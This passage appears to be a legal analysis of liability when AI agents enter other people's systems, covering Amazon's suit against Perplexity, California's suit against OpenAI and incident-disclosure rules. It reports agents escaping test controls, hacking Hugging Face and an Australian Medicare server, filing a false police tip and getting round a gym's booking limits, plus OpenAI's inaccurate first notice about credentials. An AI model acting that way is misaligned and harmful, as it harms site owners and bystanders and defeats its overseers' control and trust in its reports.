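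This test is hard to apply when an authorisation check is missing. The gym's rules barred Andrew from other members' bookings, but its server did not enforce that restriction. The Supreme Court left open whether limits written in contracts and policies count, or only technical ones. If only technical limits count, a site owner who forgot a check could struggle to use the CFAA against someone who exploited the gap. Ropes & Gray advises businesses that the statute protects them best when their data are behind clear technical barriers.

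The property map and state dashboard, which sent tokens to every visitor, would be difficult cases for the same reason. An earlier appeals ruling, hiQ v. LinkedIn, held that copying publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Running commands on a server, as an agent did at the university, looks much more like the hacking that Congress had in mind.

The $5,000 requirement would also keep many small cases out of court. A place on a gym's waitlist is worth far less than that, although the cost of responding can count toward the $5,000. In Amazon's case, the trial court included the hours employees spent building tools to detect and block the agent.

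### Whether a user's permission is enough

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon objected both before and after Comet's release. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop this, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, but then reversed that decision. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

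Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity itself was accessing the store because its servers send the assistant instructions and the assistant acts autonomously. Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop.

Perplexity answered that its computers never contacted Amazon's, and that the customer's own browser did so and then sent screenshots to Perplexity. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and argued that any intent belonged to the customer. Outside court, it accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

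The trial court called the case close but sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. It found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and on that view a customer's permission alone is not enough.

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the court considered the assistant a tool. On the evidence it had, the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the tool's help. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

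The appeals court decided only that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't have to decide whether Perplexity was authorised. It left open whether a customer's permission is enough when the site refuses the agent, how it would treat claims for negligence or similar wrongs, and whether different facts would change the result.

Legal responsibility could depend on where the browser runs. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but some agents, such as ChatGPT agent, use a browser on their developer's servers. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might treat an agent differently if it contacts websites directly from those servers. Two agents could then do the same errand in the same way and leave different people responsible, which would make little sense to the website's owner. OpenAI's test agents had no outside customer who could count as the user, so the reasoning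 that protected Perplexity would help OpenAI much less.

The ruling also carries a legal risk for users. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, the customer is the obvious person for the site's owner to pursue. The court thought it unlikely that Congress meant to punish people for shopping with Comet, but it said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against its users.

Amazon has since relied more on those terms. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

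A website can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. After hiQ won its appeal over public data, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a gym could use its membership terms against Andrew more easily than against Anthropic.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is continuing. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to change its August decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what Perplexity's servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted Amazon's, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

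At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge then dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported 1 December). No court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law.

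### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them harm. The defendant can be liable without having known that an agent was breaking into anything, as long as a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk and guarded against it.

Published test results matter because a developer that has reported its own models getting round restrictions can't easily argue that nobody could have expected it. A user who has never read such a report has a better excuse. The website's owner may also have to explain why it left out a basic check, and a court can reduce the damages if the owner was partly at fault.

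Product liability can make the claim even easier to prove, because under strict liability the claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts would first have to accept that an AI model is a product. They would also have to decide what counts as a defect in a program that behaves differently between attempts, and whether someone who gives software away, as Steinberger does, should be liable in the same way as a company that sells it.

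The kind of harm is another obstacle. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in either type of claim, and a lost place on a waitlist involves no injury or property damage. The person removed from Andrew's waitlist would probably spend more on a lawyer than the place was worth.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns harms that the state attributes to ChatGPT, not agents entering other people's systems, but it could help settle whether courts will treat a model as a product.

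### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in the company's tests. The state makes two claims, neither for negligence. It alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

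Foreseeability is central to California's argument against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

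Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites the access to Australian government websites.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The fines would be small for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations. An order controlling how the company tests its models could affect it far more.

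OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he added that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents.

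The first part of this answer could help or hurt OpenAI. If its precautions matched those of other developers, it can argue that they were reasonable at the time. But if the whole industry knew about the problem, OpenAI should have prepared for it. The improvements since July don't show whether its earlier precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### When the companies told those affected

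OpenAI and Anthropic both took weeks to discover what their agents had done. OpenAI then waited much longer before telling the organisation affected.

| | OpenAI: Medicare statistics | Anthropic: false police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told those affected | 10 September | 5–9 October |
| Time from action to discovery | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
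| Time from discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 7–11 days |
| Public disclosure | 23 September, by the Australian prime minister | 9 October, by Anthropic |

The OpenAI dates come mainly from government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. The intrusion took place at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

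OpenAI sent its first notice to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff didn't open it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency therefore added to the delay, though OpenAI could have avoided much of it by contacting someone senior. HeadTopics reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

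In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability". It said a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal files, and create a small test file. It also said its review had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* criticised the email's tone.

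Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said in a public statement, quoted by the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, that the model had retrieved credentials. The first notice had already disclosed the most serious point, that the server had carried out the model's instructions. But it was wrong about the credentials, and that error was important because an agency that believes nobody has taken its passwords and keys has less reason to replace them quickly.

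OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Smalley and Greig. The explanation would be more persuasive if the notice had been complete when it arrived. A short warning in August, with a promise of more details, would have let Services Australia start its own investigation four weeks earlier.

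Anthropic took longer to discover its incident but acted faster once it knew. The Philadelphia police complained about how long it took both to detect the tip and to report it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident, so only better monitoring would have shortened it, not a deadline that starts at discovery.

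### New duties to report

Both companies told Australia's parliament in October that it had been up to them whether to notify, and that they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The US government acted first, on 9 October, when Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Anthropic published its cases the same day. The Business Times report mentions no deadline or penalty. Several state attorneys general have also jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

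Australia began with a rapid review of the Medicare incident. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and said that AI companies would have to report breaches. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government has not released the review's findings.

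The Australian government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027 and set up a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. Until parliament passes a law, the owner of an Australian website may still depend on a developer's willingness to tell them what its agent did.

Companies that report on time would probably get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. Such protection could let a careless company off lightly, but a company that expects a heavy fine for whatever it finds has less reason to search its old records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. The law would also need to require companies to keep and search these records, since companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

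A duty on AI developers might not have helped the person on Andrew's waitlist either. Andrew ran the agent himself and was the one who knew what it had done, but no reported rule required him to tell the gym or that person.
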